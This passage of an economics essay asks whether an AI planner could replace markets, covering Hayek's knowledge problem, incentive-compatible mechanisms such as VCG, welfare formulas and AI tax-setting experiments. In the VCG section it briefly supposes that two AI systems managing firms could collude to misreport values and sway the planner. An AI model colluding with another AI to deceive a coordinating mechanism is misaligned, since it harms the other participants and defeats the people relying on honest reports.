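Mises's concession about unmet wants weakens his argument more than he thought. A shadow price measures the loss from doing without one unit of a resource, and Kantorovich later showed how to calculate it without any trade. That loss is measured in points of score, which gives the planner the common unit Mises thought impossible. Suppose the bread-and-medicine economy is considering a railway that would use up 6 units of labour and 3 of energy. When the two products count equally, both shadow prices are 1/3, so diverting these resources would lower the score by 6 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/3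 = 3 points. When medicine counts three times as much, the shadow prices are 1.5 for labour and 0 for energy, so the loss is 6 × 1.5 + 3 × 0 = 9 points. If the railway would add 5 points by saving resources on transport, the planner should build it under the first goal but not the second.

Some of his followers do not accept this. Joseph Salerno, in a postscript to Mises's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argues that even planners who could see market prices for consumer goods would never know what any production process cost in forgone alternatives. That is wrong as a claim about logic, since the railway calculation gives exactly that cost. It is more persuasive about a real railway, which might last fifty years. Its value depends on what people will want to ship decades from now and on machines that nobody has invented. In a market, people who buy land and locomotives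 bet their own money on such guesses, and prices reflect their bets. A planner would also need a source for these guesses. Mises's argument therefore survives mostly as a question about where the data come from, which was Hayek's question.

### Hayek and the price of tin

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no mind has all the facts needed to work out the best use of resources, though he accepted that a mind with those facts could do it by logic. Besides scientific knowledge, which experts can collect, an economy depends on what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, one person knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty, while another knows of an idle machine or of surplus stock that could meet a customer's needs during an interruption in supplies. Hayek thought that such knowledge could not reach a planning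 office as statistics, because a statistician producing a total has to treat things that differ in place and quality as identical, and a decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A cannery might then use thinner plate or switch to glass. Switching raises the price of glass, so other users of glass use less of it too. Most of these people never learn why tin became scarcer, and Hayek points out that they do not need to. They only need to know that tin now costs more, which each of them combines with a great deal of private knowledge about their own business.

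A planner could send out a shadow price for tin in the same way, but to calculate the right one, it would have to know how easily every cannery could switch to glass. In a market, nobody needs to know this about every cannery, because each one considers its own ability to switch when it decides how much tin to buy.

Hayek extended the argument in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He thought that economic competition, like a race, would be pointless if people already knew who would win. Its purpose is to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused, such as who can make something most cheaply or which things are worth making. Much of what a worker knows is an ability to notice opportunities, which the worker could not list on a form for a government agency.

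He also conceded that an economy could produce more than any market does if somebody could enter everyone's knowledge into a computer, but he knew of no way to do that. He didn't claim that anybody could measure how well competition finds useful facts, since nobody can count the facts it misses. He relied on history, where he thought societies with competition had done better. That is reasonable evidence about the planners of his day, but none of them had a superintelligence.

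### The revival of the debate

Soon after ChatGPT launched, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) asked whether an AI that absorbs huge amounts of data might make central planning more efficient than markets. He answered that this was only a superficial challenge to Hayek, who was concerned with adapting to change and creating new information, not only with processing existing numbers. Acemoglu also worried about concentrated power, regardless of who did the calculations. He thought the deeper challenge came from markets themselves, in which a few large companies may end up supplying most people's information. He therefore wanted regulation to keep knowledge and decisions dispersed.

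Martin Sandbu, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, was more hopeful in 2026. He suggested that AI could go beyond prices by predicting who wants what and who can make it at what cost "better than market prices could ever summarise". Streetwise Professor quotes the sentence in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, one of several hostile replies. Spyridon Samothrakis's *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (2024) provides some of the technical background, pointing out that computerised planning already has close links with AI through shared methods such as optimisation and machine learning. For instance, a machine-learning system could study ten years of coat sales alongside the weather and people's ages and incomes, then forecast how many coats of each size a town will buy next winter without needing a theory of why people like coats.

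Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig make the most detailed argument on this side in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns knowledge that used to stay in people's heads into data that a computer can copy, and it lets one decision-maker process far more of that data. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but executives at Walmart's head office, with detailed sales records, may now know better.

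Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a small chain of cafés. Each café is worthless without local knowledge of its customers. A manager who owns the café has more to gain from learning what the neighbourhood likes. If that knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the business as a whole earns more when the managers own the cafés. If AI can copy it to headquarters, central ownership is better whenever

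λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times as productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of its value that the effort would keep if the manager worked without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better when coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as productive. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better when the gain is smaller.

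With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a hundred similar cafés and the same α, central control is better only if λ exceeds about 2.4 when headquarters can follow fifty of them, or about 1.2 when it can follow them all. Better AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, and so favours central control.

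Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe real cases, such as Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used a computer in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. But a cookie company buys its butter at a market price and loses customers if its cookies are bad. Mises had already noticed that a state-owned firm can keep sensible accounts as long as it operates within a market economy. The model and the cases show that AI may favour larger firms with less independent managers, but not that an economy could do without the prices those firms use.

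### What better data could fix

A planner could now know about Hayek's half-empty steamer. A ship can transmit its position and free space every minute, and a computer can use that record without combining it with those of other ships. The same is true of idle machines and surplus stock, as long as their owners allow sensors to be installed. Hayek's objection that statistics lump such details together was a good one against monthly paper reports, but it does not apply to an AI that can read every record separately.

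*Tacit knowledge*, which people can use but cannot put into words, is a harder case. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses during a loan meeting that something is wrong, but could not list the cues in the borrower's posture and speech that alerted her. The institute acknowledges that cars now drive themselves, although Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, thought that instruction in theory could never replace a driver's skill. It answers that driving is a narrow physical task, whereas the bank manager interprets what people mean, with her own reputation at risk, and that more processing power cannot close the gap.

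The institute offers little support for this claim. A learning system can do without the bank manager's explanation if it has examples of meetings and of what later happened to the loans, just as a machine could learn from Asimov's cotton buyers by handling the tufts they had graded. The institute has a stronger case when it says that somebody has to decide what to record. A transcript leaves out the handshake, and if the handshake mattered, no amount of computing will recover it. It also seems odd to assume that a superintelligence could not interpret a meeting, though it is unclear whether it would be present or have enough of the record.

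Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other limits. AI systems learn common cases better than rare ones and predict ordinary tastes better than eccentric ones. Signals also take time to travel, so a robot on Mars must make some decisions itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the first two limits to shrink as AI improves, but the signal delay to Mars will remain.

### What nobody knows yet

Other facts are missing from the data because they do not exist yet. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from the Dutch pension manager APG, gives the example of the iPhone. Consumers were not asking for one in 2006, and Apple found out how much demand there was by making it. The Cosmos Institute gives the similar example of the Walkman. Sony's surveys indicated that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record, and most of the company agreed. But Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had noticed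 people carrying large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman anyway in 1979.

These stories show that surveys can be wrong, but not that the result was unpredictable, since Morita predicted it from evidence that anyone could see. A superintelligence might make such guesses more often and more accurately than he did, but it would still have to test them. Whether a new alloy cracks after ten winters, or whether people tire of a gadget after a month, depends on events that have not happened. An AI can run the tests itself, so the need for experiments does not establish a need for private companies.

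APG then asks the harder question of who would decide what ideas to test and when to give up on them. In a market, an inventor turned down by one investor can try another. If one AI makes every decision and underrates portable music, nobody builds the Walkman, and the AI never sees the sales that would have shown it was wrong. The AI could guard against this by setting aside money for ideas that it expects to fail, or by letting people fund projects that it dislikes, but either precaution would mean not relying on its own best judgement for some decisions.

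Emanuele Martinelli, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, thinks that no AI could plan an economy. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, he complains that Mises and Hayek never made clear whether planning is impossible in practice, which better technology might change, or impossible by its nature. He argues that it is impossible by its nature. He distinguishes *reactive* agents, which work out how to reach a goal they already have, from *proactive* agents, which can produce new goals. A market, he argues, depends on entrepreneurs, who are proactive, and neither an AI nor a public authority can replace them.

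There is no obvious reason why this would be true of every possible AI, and a superintelligence might well be good at thinking of things worth making. Martinelli's distinction still matters, because if discovery needs an agent that sets its own ultimate goals, an AI good enough to replace entrepreneurs would be pursuing goals that nobody had given it. But his argument fails if discovery only needs new intermediate goals, such as making music portable, in the service of a fixed final one, because a reactive AI could do that. This seems more likely, since Morita's project served an ordinary aim of a company that sold electronics.

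The Cosmos Institute also uses a story from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child, then sees that it is a plastic container full of marbles, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. Kirzner argues that having the facts is different from being alert to what they make possible. But a capable AI would probably be good at noticing that two known facts fit together. The Walkman is a better example for the critics, because it depended on a fact that nobody had.

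### If the AI replaces the choices it learns from

Hanley's objection about data also applies to Sandbu's suggestion that AI could collect prices from vast numbers of transactions. As Streetwise Professor and Boboc argue, a planner that replaces markets loses the source of its data.

The forecast of coat sales shows how this would happen. In the first winter, the AI has ten years of purchase records and might distribute the coats very well. By the tenth winter, nobody has bought a coat for a decade. Fashions and jobs have changed, and some people have had children. The AI can see who wears which coat, but not what they would have given up for a different one. It could ask them, but people will ask for the better coat if they lose nothing by doing so. Prediction cannot fully replace the evidence from purchases, because without it the AI would never find out which predictions were wrong.

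An AI planner can meet much of this objection by letting consumers choose what to buy. It would pay people an income, sell goods at prices that match demand to supply, and make more of whatever sells for more than the shadow value of its inputs. If people also choose their jobs, the planner learns something about how they value free time. Streetwise Professor lists this among the preferences that no data set contains.

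Consumer choice supplies less information about production. Shoppers can show that they want coats, but not that a mill could weave the cloth with a tenth less wool. The planner also sees choices only among goods already on offer, so it needs a way for outsiders to propose new ones. Peter Boettke, one of the best-known defenders of Mises and Hayek, argues that markets are a source of such discoveries. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) starts from his paper with Rosolino Candela on "technosocialism", and *Markets and Machines* (Boettke and Giguère, 2026) maintains that even AI cannot close planners' information gaps or replace discovery by markets. That seems right for a planner that assigns everything. The argument is much weaker against a planner that keeps consumer choice and a free choice of job and lets anybody start a business, but such an economy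 already contains most of a market.

Streetwise Professor describes a working compromise used in electricity grids. In parts of the United States, power stations submit offers to sell and customers submit bids to buy. A central computer then decides which stations will run, at prices that vary by location and can change every few minutes. The computer does the planning but relies on the traders for its facts, which may be inaccurate because a power station that expects a shortage has a reason to ask for more than its costs.

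### Good results and next year's target

Hospitals and factories can also gain by misreporting, as power stations can. A hospital that expects the planner to cut every request by a third will ask for twelve ventilators when it needs eight. A mill that can weave 1,000 metres of cloth a day will report 800, so that it has an easier week or some cloth to sell privately. Economists call facts like the hospital's real need and the mill's real capacity *private information*, because others can learn them only from what the people who know them say or do. The hospital and the mill could easily report these facts but choose not to, whereas Hayek's workers could not report everything they knew.

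Soviet planning made the problem worse through what economists call the *ratchet effect*. Planners based a factory's target partly on its output the year before, so a good result led to a harder target. For example, a factory might be able to make 120 tractors in a good year and 100 in a bad one, and its manager might earn a bonus for meeting a target that starts at 100. If he makes 120 in a good year, the target rises to 120, and he loses his bonus in the next bad year. He can earn the bonus every year by making only 100. The economy then loses 20 tractors every good year, and the records show a steady output of 100.

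A more intelligent planner would not necessarily do better here, and may do worse. If an AI updated every target each night, workers would have a reason to hide a better method from the first day. Customers could also have a reason to hide what they want. If the AI used each purchase to estimate the most a customer would pay, and charged that much next time, customers would learn to hold back from buying things they wanted. Purchases would then be a less reliable guide to what people want.

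A planner can weaken the ratchet by promising to leave a target alone for, say, five years, whatever the factory produces in the meantime. The manager then gains from working at full capacity. But the planner has to keep the promise even after learning that the target is far too low, which means deliberately ignoring useful information. People must also believe that the planner will keep it. An AI's intelligence would not be enough to convince them, although an AI whose program people could inspect might be easier to hold to a promise than a ministry.

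### A payment rule that rewards honesty

Another approach is to change what people gain by lying. The main method is the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule*, or VCG, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. The planner asks everybody what each possible outcome is worth to them and picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then charges each person for the loss their report causes everybody else.

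Suppose three residents disagree about a bus route, which can run along North Road or South Road at the same cost. Dora would pay $30 to have it on North Road and Emil $20, while Farah would pay $40 to have it on South Road. North Road wins by $50 to $40. To find Dora's charge, the planner leaves her out. Emil and Farah alone would choose South Road, worth $40 to them in total, but because of Dora they get North Road, worth $20. Dora pays the difference of $20. Without Emil, South Road would win by $40 to $30, so he pays $10. Farah pays nothing because North Road would win without her too.

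| Resident | Preferred road | Worth to them | Charge | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | North | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Emil | North | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Farah | South | $40 | $0 | $0 |

None of them can do better by lying. If Dora claims that North Road is worth $90 to her, it still wins and she still pays $20, because her charge depends only on what the others say. If she claims $15, South Road wins and she loses her $10 gain. Farah could win by claiming $60, but she would then have to pay the $50 her choice costs the others, for a route worth $40 to her.

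The general reason is short. Write vᵢ(x) for what outcome x is worth to person i. The charge to person i is

(the highest total the others could have had without i) − (the total the others get from x)

Subtracting this charge from vᵢ(x) leaves person i with

vᵢ(x) + (the total the others get from x) − (the highest total the others could have had without i)

Person i's report cannot change the last term. The first two terms add up to person i's true value plus the values the others report, and the planner maximizes that sum if person i tells the truth. Telling the truth is therefore person i's best choice whatever the others report, true or false.

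One drawback is that the planner is left with $30 from Dora and Emil, which it cannot give to any of the three residents. If it shared the money equally, each would get $10, but Farah could then claim that South Road was worth $49. North Road would still win, but Dora's charge would rise to $29 and Emil's to $19, and Farah's share would rise to $16. Sharing the money therefore gives people a reason to lie that they did not have before.

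Collusion is a more serious problem. Suppose that South Road is really worth $80 to Farah, so it should win. Dora and Emil agree that each will claim $100 for North Road, which now wins by $200 to $80. It would still win with only one of their claims, so neither of them pays anything. The three residents together are $30 worse off than if South Road had won. Two neighbours can easily arrange this, and two AI systems that manage firms could probably do it faster.

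The rule also measures value in money, so a rich resident can easily outbid a poor one who needs the bus more. And it requires the planner to find the outcome with the highest total value. If the problem is too large to solve exactly and the AI picks a good plan instead of the best one, the guarantee of honesty generally fails, because somebody may be able to steer the AI towards a better plan by lying.

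### When some worthwhile trades must fail

VCG has a different budget problem when one person sells to another. If we ignore the pollution, a drum of solvent costs the works $60 to make and is worth $100 to the furniture maker. Under VCG, the buyer pays the seller's cost of $60, and the seller receives the buyer's value of $100. Both tell the truth and the trade goes ahead, but someone has to cover the $40 difference.

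Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that better rules cannot remove this difficulty. Their theorem covers one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Each party knows privately what the item is worth to them. The two values are statistically independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so either could be higher. Both parties care only about their average gain in money. Under these conditions, no procedure can carry out every worthwhile trade if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider puts in money. The buyer gains by understating the item's value and the seller by overstating it, so some deals that would benefit both fall through.

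If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25, and so loses about 16% of the gains that perfect information would allow.

The theorem applies to ordinary bargaining as much as to planning, so it gives no reason to prefer markets. It also applies however intelligent the planner is, because it is about what people choose to reveal. An AI planner can escape it only by changing one of the conditions. It can subsidise trades with taxes raised elsewhere, though those taxes usually do some harm. It can force people to take part, which makes it possible to complete every worthwhile trade and balance the budget on average, although some people will expect to lose. Or it can find out what the item is worth to the buyer and the seller without relying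 on their word. The loss also shrinks quickly when many buyers and sellers trade the same good, because no one person's misreporting has much effect on the price.

### Finding out without asking

A superintelligence would probably see through many of the Soviet manager's tricks, because it could estimate how many tractors a factory could make from its electricity use and deliveries of parts. It could also compare factories. If nineteen mills weave 1,000 metres a day on the same looms and the twentieth reports 800, the AI has reason to question that report. This method needs little intrusion, but it works only if the AI can see how the mills differ and the mills have not all agreed to report 800.

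To learn what one drum of solvent is worth to one print shop, the AI would need the shop's order book, its stock levels, the prices its customers would accept, and any messages in which the owner discusses a substitute. For a household, it might need data on purchases and movements, medical records, private conversations, and perhaps measurements of attention or stress. It would have to keep collecting this information because circumstances and tastes change. Even then, it would be estimating what people would do at prices they had never faced.

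People who knew about the monitoring would change their behavior to mislead the AI. A manager who learns that it estimates capacity from camera footage can run the line slowly, and a patient who learns that it allocates care by watching how people walk can limp. Keeping up an act for months is harder than lying on a form, so monitoring would reduce misreporting but not eliminate it. People could also use their own AI systems to work out which signals the governing AI relies on.

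People would have good reason to misreport what they know, because a planner that knew the print shop's highest acceptable price could take the shop's whole gain from the trade. Keeping some facts private lets people keep a share of the gains from what they produce and buy, apart from any other value they place on privacy. Pigovian Max, which would set only a single charge on solvent, would not need to see the shop's order book.

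## Writing a goal for the economy as a formula

Even with perfect data, an AI planner would need a formula for scoring outcomes. A market doesn't need one, because buyers and sellers pursue their own ends and nobody has to state how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Economists have proved that a market's results can still be good in a limited sense, and the limits show what a planner would have to add.

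### What a market leaves open

The *first welfare theorem* is the result that competitive markets are Pareto efficient. It requires good information, no market power, no externalities, and people who would always like a little more of something.

To prove this, suppose another allocation made Gita better off and nobody worse off. Gita's new bundle of goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can be cheaper than their old one, or they could have bought it and spent the difference on something extra. At market prices, the new allocation is therefore worth more than everything the economy now supplies. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the new allocation is impossible.

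Under the *second welfare theorem*, a competitive market can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. The theorem also requires that people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes and that production have no set-up costs like those of the medicine factory. The transfers must be *lump-sum*, meaning that nothing people do can change what they pay or receive. An income tax is not lump-sum because people can reduce their bill by earning less. A tax on inborn talent would be lump-sum, but talent is private information, and people would have a strong incentive to hide it.

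Neither theorem helps anyone choose between efficient allocations. If two hungry people share twelve loaves, every division that uses up the bread is efficient, including twelve for one and none for the other. Giving them five each and letting two loaves go stale is inefficient. Yet moving from five each to twelve and none is not a Pareto improvement, because one person loses five loaves. Almost every real economic policy has a loser, so a planner that accepted only Pareto improvements would hardly ever act.

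Parson thinks Pigovian Max could avoid comparing people if, after charging for harm, it divided the remaining gain from each transaction by a fixed rule, such as equal shares for buyer and seller. But estimating the harm already involves comparing people. The people downstream of the solvent works valued the damage at $25 a drum. Poorer people would have less money to offer for clean water and might value the same damage at $10, in which case the $10 filter would no longer save more than it costs. Counting a dollar of harm equally for everyone therefore gives the rich more protection.

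Valuing all consumption at market prices, as McAllester does, has the same effect. Suppose a laboratory can spend a week growing orchids, for which a collector would pay $100, or making insulin for a diabetic who has only $60. A planner that maximizes consumption weighted by price grows the orchids. If the government moves $50 from the collector to the diabetic, who can then pay $110, the planner makes the insulin, although neither person's needs have changed. McAllester suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. That would help, but he also notes that a sick person may need the same goods more than a healthy one does.

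### One person's wellbeing

To do better, a planner needs a *social welfare function*, an objective function that combines many people's wellbeing into one score for society. Whoever writes it must decide how to measure each person's wellbeing and how to combine the measurements.

Purchases are the easiest measure to collect. Economists who use them rely on *revealed preference*, the assumption that people who choose something want it more than the alternatives and are better off for having it. Parson considers this a good starting point for a liberal state, because otherwise somebody else often decides what is good for you. He also thinks it is obviously false in many cases. A gambler who spends $300 a week on slot machines and wishes he could stop would count as getting at least $300 worth of benefit from them. Parson adds that many businesses make their money from such weaknesses.

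Parson therefore favors *considered preferences*, what a person would want after reflection, free from impulse and manipulation. Each person would have an AI assistant, called Mini-Max, that observes them, asks about their hopes and regrets, and gives the planner only what it needs for economic decisions. If the gambler told his assistant he wanted to cut down, the planner could let him keep playing but make each successive game more expensive and put the extra money into his pension.

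Considered preferences can be a misleading measure of wellbeing because they extend beyond a person's own life. After long thought, an astronomer might choose to live on rice to pay for a telescope that will produce no discoveries until after her death, and she would be hungry even though she got what she wanted. Parson wants the measure to include people's concern for one another. But when the planner added up everyone's wellbeing, it would count that of a child with two devoted parents three times and that of an orphan only once. To avoid this, the planner would have to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others, which people may find hard to do even with an assistant's help.

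A planner could instead ask people how happy they are on a scale from 0 to 10. Their answers can reflect problems that their purchases don't, such as loneliness. But people get used to bad conditions. A woman whose family has never let her study or take a job may answer 8 because she no longer hopes for anything else, and a planner that trusted her answer would spend money on somebody who gave a lower number instead. The economist Amartya Sen made this kind of adaptation a central objection to judging lives by satisfaction. One person's 8 also may not mean the same as another's.

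An *objective list* counts goods such as health, knowledge and friendship whether or not the person asks for them. It would register the woman's lack of schooling. It would also give a low score to a monk who spent years choosing a life of poverty, celibacy and silence, and the planner would keep trying to fix that life.

Because these measures fail in different cases, a planner could use them to check one another. If what the gambler buys conflicts with what he says about it, the planner has good reason to ask him more questions. Considered preferences seem the best default, since they let the person concerned decide. But when the measures still disagree after everybody knows the facts, the planner needs a rule for choosing between them, and more data will not provide one.

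### Adding people together

Parson argues that a liberal state must use some kind of sum of individual wellbeing, perhaps with extra weight for the worst-off. But liberalism doesn't require such a sum. John Rawls, one of the most influential liberal philosophers of the twentieth century, rejected such sums and held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off.

A formula that the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970 covers a range of views between simple addition and a concern only for the poorest:

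W = Σᵢ yᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or W = Σᵢ ln yᵢ when ε = 1

Here yᵢ is person i's income, which stands in for wellbeing, and ε is the planner's aversion to inequality. When ε is 0, the formula adds up incomes. When ε is 1, it adds up their logarithms, so doubling anyone's income has the same value whether they are rich or poor. As ε grows without limit, only the poorest person's income matters.

Suppose policy A gives two people incomes of 100 and 20, and policy B gives them 60 and 50. Policy A produces more in total, 120 compared with 110. With ε at 0.5, the score is twice the sum of the square roots of the incomes. Policy A scores 2 × (10 + 4.47) = 28.9 and policy B scores 2 × (7.75 + 7.07) = 29.6, so B scores higher.

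| Aversion to inequality (ε) | Score of A (100 and 20) | Score of B (60 and 50) | Better policy | Value of an extra unit to somebody with 20, compared with somebody with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 110 | A | the same |
| 0.25 | 54.8 | 53.8 | A | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 28.9 | 29.6 | B | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 7.60 | 8.01 | B | 5 times |
| 2 | −0.060 | −0.037 | B | 25 times |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The ranking changes when ε is about 0.34. The last column gives a more intuitive way to choose ε. A small transfer from the richer person to the poorer one usually loses some of the money, for instance to administration. With ε at 1, a small transfer from somebody with 100 to somebody with 20 is worth making even if almost four-fifths of the money is lost. With ε at 0.25, it is worth making only if less than about a third is lost.

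Research can show how quickly extra income stops improving people's lives, which is relevant to the choice of ε. But people who agree about that may still disagree about how much priority the worse-off deserve, and a small disagreement is enough to reverse the choice between policies A and B. The formula also assumes that people with the same income are equally well off, so the planner would have to adjust the income figures it uses for people with, say, expensive medical needs.

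### Time, risk and the environment

Parson suggests that four numbers would come close to specifying the planner's whole goal: an aversion to inequality, a discount rate, an aversion to risk, and a weight for non-economic goods, such as a healthy environment, relative to consumption. He thinks these are few and simple enough for a legislature to debate.

The *discount rate* sets how much less a benefit counts the later it arrives. At a rate of r, a benefit t years away is divided by (1 + r)^t. A benefit of 100 units a century from now counts as about 25 at 1.4% a year and about 2 at 4%. If a sea wall costs 10 units today and prevents 100 units of damage in a century, the planner should build it at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Economists have disagreed by about this much over climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used about 1.4%, while William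 Nordhaus and other critics preferred rates closer to what investors earn.

There are two different reasons to discount. Later generations will probably be richer, so an extra unit will do less for them. A planner might also have a *pure time preference*, which means that it counts people's wellbeing for less simply because they live later. A standard approximation combines the two:

r ≈ δ + εg

where δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of income per person, and ε is the same aversion to inequality as in Atkinson's formula. Stern's figure comes from setting δ at 0.1%, ε at 1 and g at 1.3%.

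So the four numbers are not independent. Suppose a legislature raises ε from 1 to 2 to help today's poor. The discount rate then rises to 2.7%, the 100 units count as only about 7, and the planner cancels the sea wall. The legislature could avoid this by fixing the discount rate separately, as Parson proposes, but it would have to know whether the rate applied to goods or to wellbeing.

A planner needs separate numbers for its aversion to inequality and its aversion to risks to society as a whole, even though both favour an even spread of outcomes. For example, if every village grows its own crops, half of the villages go hungry each year. If they all grow the same crop, nobody goes hungry in a good year and everybody does in a bad one, with even odds of each. Every villager faces a 50% chance of hunger under either plan, but a planner that dislikes inequality will prefer the single crop,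 while one that dislikes risks to society as a whole will prefer the local crops.

Parson expects the weight on non-economic goods to be the main control on the size of the economy. For example, suppose that in the bread-and-medicine economy the two goods count equally, each unit of bread gives off a unit of smoke, and the planner subtracts a penalty from the score for each unit of smoke. With a penalty of 0.4, the best plan is still 40 bread and 30 medicine. With a penalty of 0.6, a unit of bread adds only 0.4 to the score, so the planner makes no bread and 50 medicine, and total output falls from 70 to 50. Parson thinks environmental limits of this kind will matter more as machines take over work, because the supply of labour will no longer limit production.

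### What four numbers leave out

Maximizing total wellbeing doesn't protect individual rights. Suppose a thousand people with incomes of 50 could each gain 1% if one other person's income fell from 50 to 0.01 and he starved. If wellbeing is measured as the logarithm of income, the thousand gain a total of about 9.95 points and he loses about 8.5, so the planner would make the trade. Raising ε to 2 would make the planner refuse, but it would still accept if more than about half a million people each gained 1%.

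A planner could treat rights as constraints instead, like the limit on labour, so that no gain in score could outweigh them. That works well for a rule against deliberately starving somebody. It is harder to apply to risks, because a planner forbidden to accept any chance of killing someone could not build a road. Parson relies partly on protections outside the formula. He wants the AI to explain its decisions, and people to be able to get independent review, and correction or compensation where warranted.

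Future people raise a problem that no discount rate can solve, because economic policy affects how many of them there will be. Ten people with 60 each have a total of 600, and twenty people with 40 each have a total of 800, so a planner that maximizes the total prefers the larger population and one that maximizes the average prefers the smaller. Logarithms make the problem worse because the score depends on the units of income. A person with $500 adds ln 500, or about 6.2, if the planner measures income in dollars, but ln 0.5, or about −0.7, if it uses thousands of dollars. The choice of units never changes the ranking of policies for a fixed population, but when the population can change, it determines whether the birth of another poor person counts as good or bad. Somebody would have to specify a fifth number, the level at which a life starts to add to the total.

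The calculation would mostly leave out animals. Parson's planner learns about wellbeing from people's conversations with their assistants, and animals can't have those conversations. A hen's suffering would count only if some person minded it, or if the people writing the formula included it among the non-economic goods. They would then have to decide how much it counts compared with a person's suffering.

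The formula also gives no value to deciding for oneself. If the AI correctly predicted which job somebody would choose and assigned it to them, the score would be the same as if they had chosen it, because their income and working conditions would be the same. People who think that choosing matters in itself would want the formula to include it. But if the planner treated choice as one more good, it could remove choice in exchange for enough of another good, such as bread. Parson protects choice mainly by letting the planner change only prices.

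### An AI that sets taxes

Researchers have tested how well an AI can pursue a formula it is given, mostly by having it set taxes in a simulated economy. The best-known experiment is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), in which the workers and the planner are both neural networks that learn by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

Four or ten workers move around a grid, gathering wood and stone, trading, and building houses. Building a house earns a worker 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. The skilled workers learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell, although nobody had programmed them to specialize. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner has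 data on incomes and trades but not on skills.

In one version, the planner maximizes the product of equality and productivity:

score = (1 − N/(N−1) × Gini) × total income

N is the number of workers, and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality that equals 0 when everyone has the same amount. The bracket equals 1 under complete equality and 0 when one person has everything. Policy A, with incomes of 100 and 20, scores 1/3 × 120 = 40. Policy B, with incomes of 60 and 50, scores 10/11 × 110 = 100.

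The formula favours the poor more strongly than an even balance between its two aims would suggest. With two people, the score always equals twice the poorer person's income. With four, an extra coin adds 2 points if it goes to the poorest worker, 4/3 for the second poorest, 2/3 for the third, and nothing for the richest. The score also leaves out how hard people work. Zheng and colleagues tested another objective that counts effort and gives more weight to people with low incomes.

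They compared their planner with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra unit of income as

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

where G is the weight that society puts on extra income for people above that level, a is larger when very high incomes are rarer, and e is the *elasticity*, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax rates. If a is 1.5 and e is 0.25, the best rate is about 73% when G is 0 and about 57% when G is 0.5. The Saez formula therefore also depends on a judgement about whose income matters.

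In a simple economy where each worker makes one decision, the AI found almost the same tax rates as the Saez formula. In the economy with building and trade, its score for equality times productivity was more than 12% higher than the formula's with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. An earlier preprint, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a gain of 16%. On the objective that counts effort, the gains were about 8% with four workers and 2% with ten.

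The AI did better partly because the Saez formula assumes that workers do not affect one another. When the tax on the best builder rose, she bought less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of workers outside her tax bracket. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at 0.87, but Zheng and colleagues searched for the value that suited the formula best, which was about 3, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The AI still did better even though high earners learned to concentrate their income in certain years to pay less tax.

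The simulated economy had only ten workers on a grid, however, and Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions do not apply to the real world. They also could not explain the AI's tax schedules intuitively. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this field, that the original planner's rates exceeded 50% at every income and reached 80% on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. The experiment also did not show which objective was better. The Saez formula always beat a version of the US federal tax schedule on the objective that counts effort, but the US schedule often won on equality times productivity.

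### Votes instead of a formula

Tacchetti and colleagues also describe an experiment that used votes as the objective. In each round, four people receive coins and decide how many to put into a common pool. One player receives 10 coins, and the others sometimes receive as few as 2. The pool grows, and an AI divides it among them. Players try two ways of dividing the pool and vote for the one they prefer. The researchers trained the AI to win the votes of neural networks that imitated human players, then tested the trained AI on new groups of real people.

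The AI learned to pay players according to the share of their own coins they put in, so a poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did as well as a rich one who gave 10 out of 10. It paid back very little to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. This rule won more votes than either the researchers' own rules or rules that human players operated.

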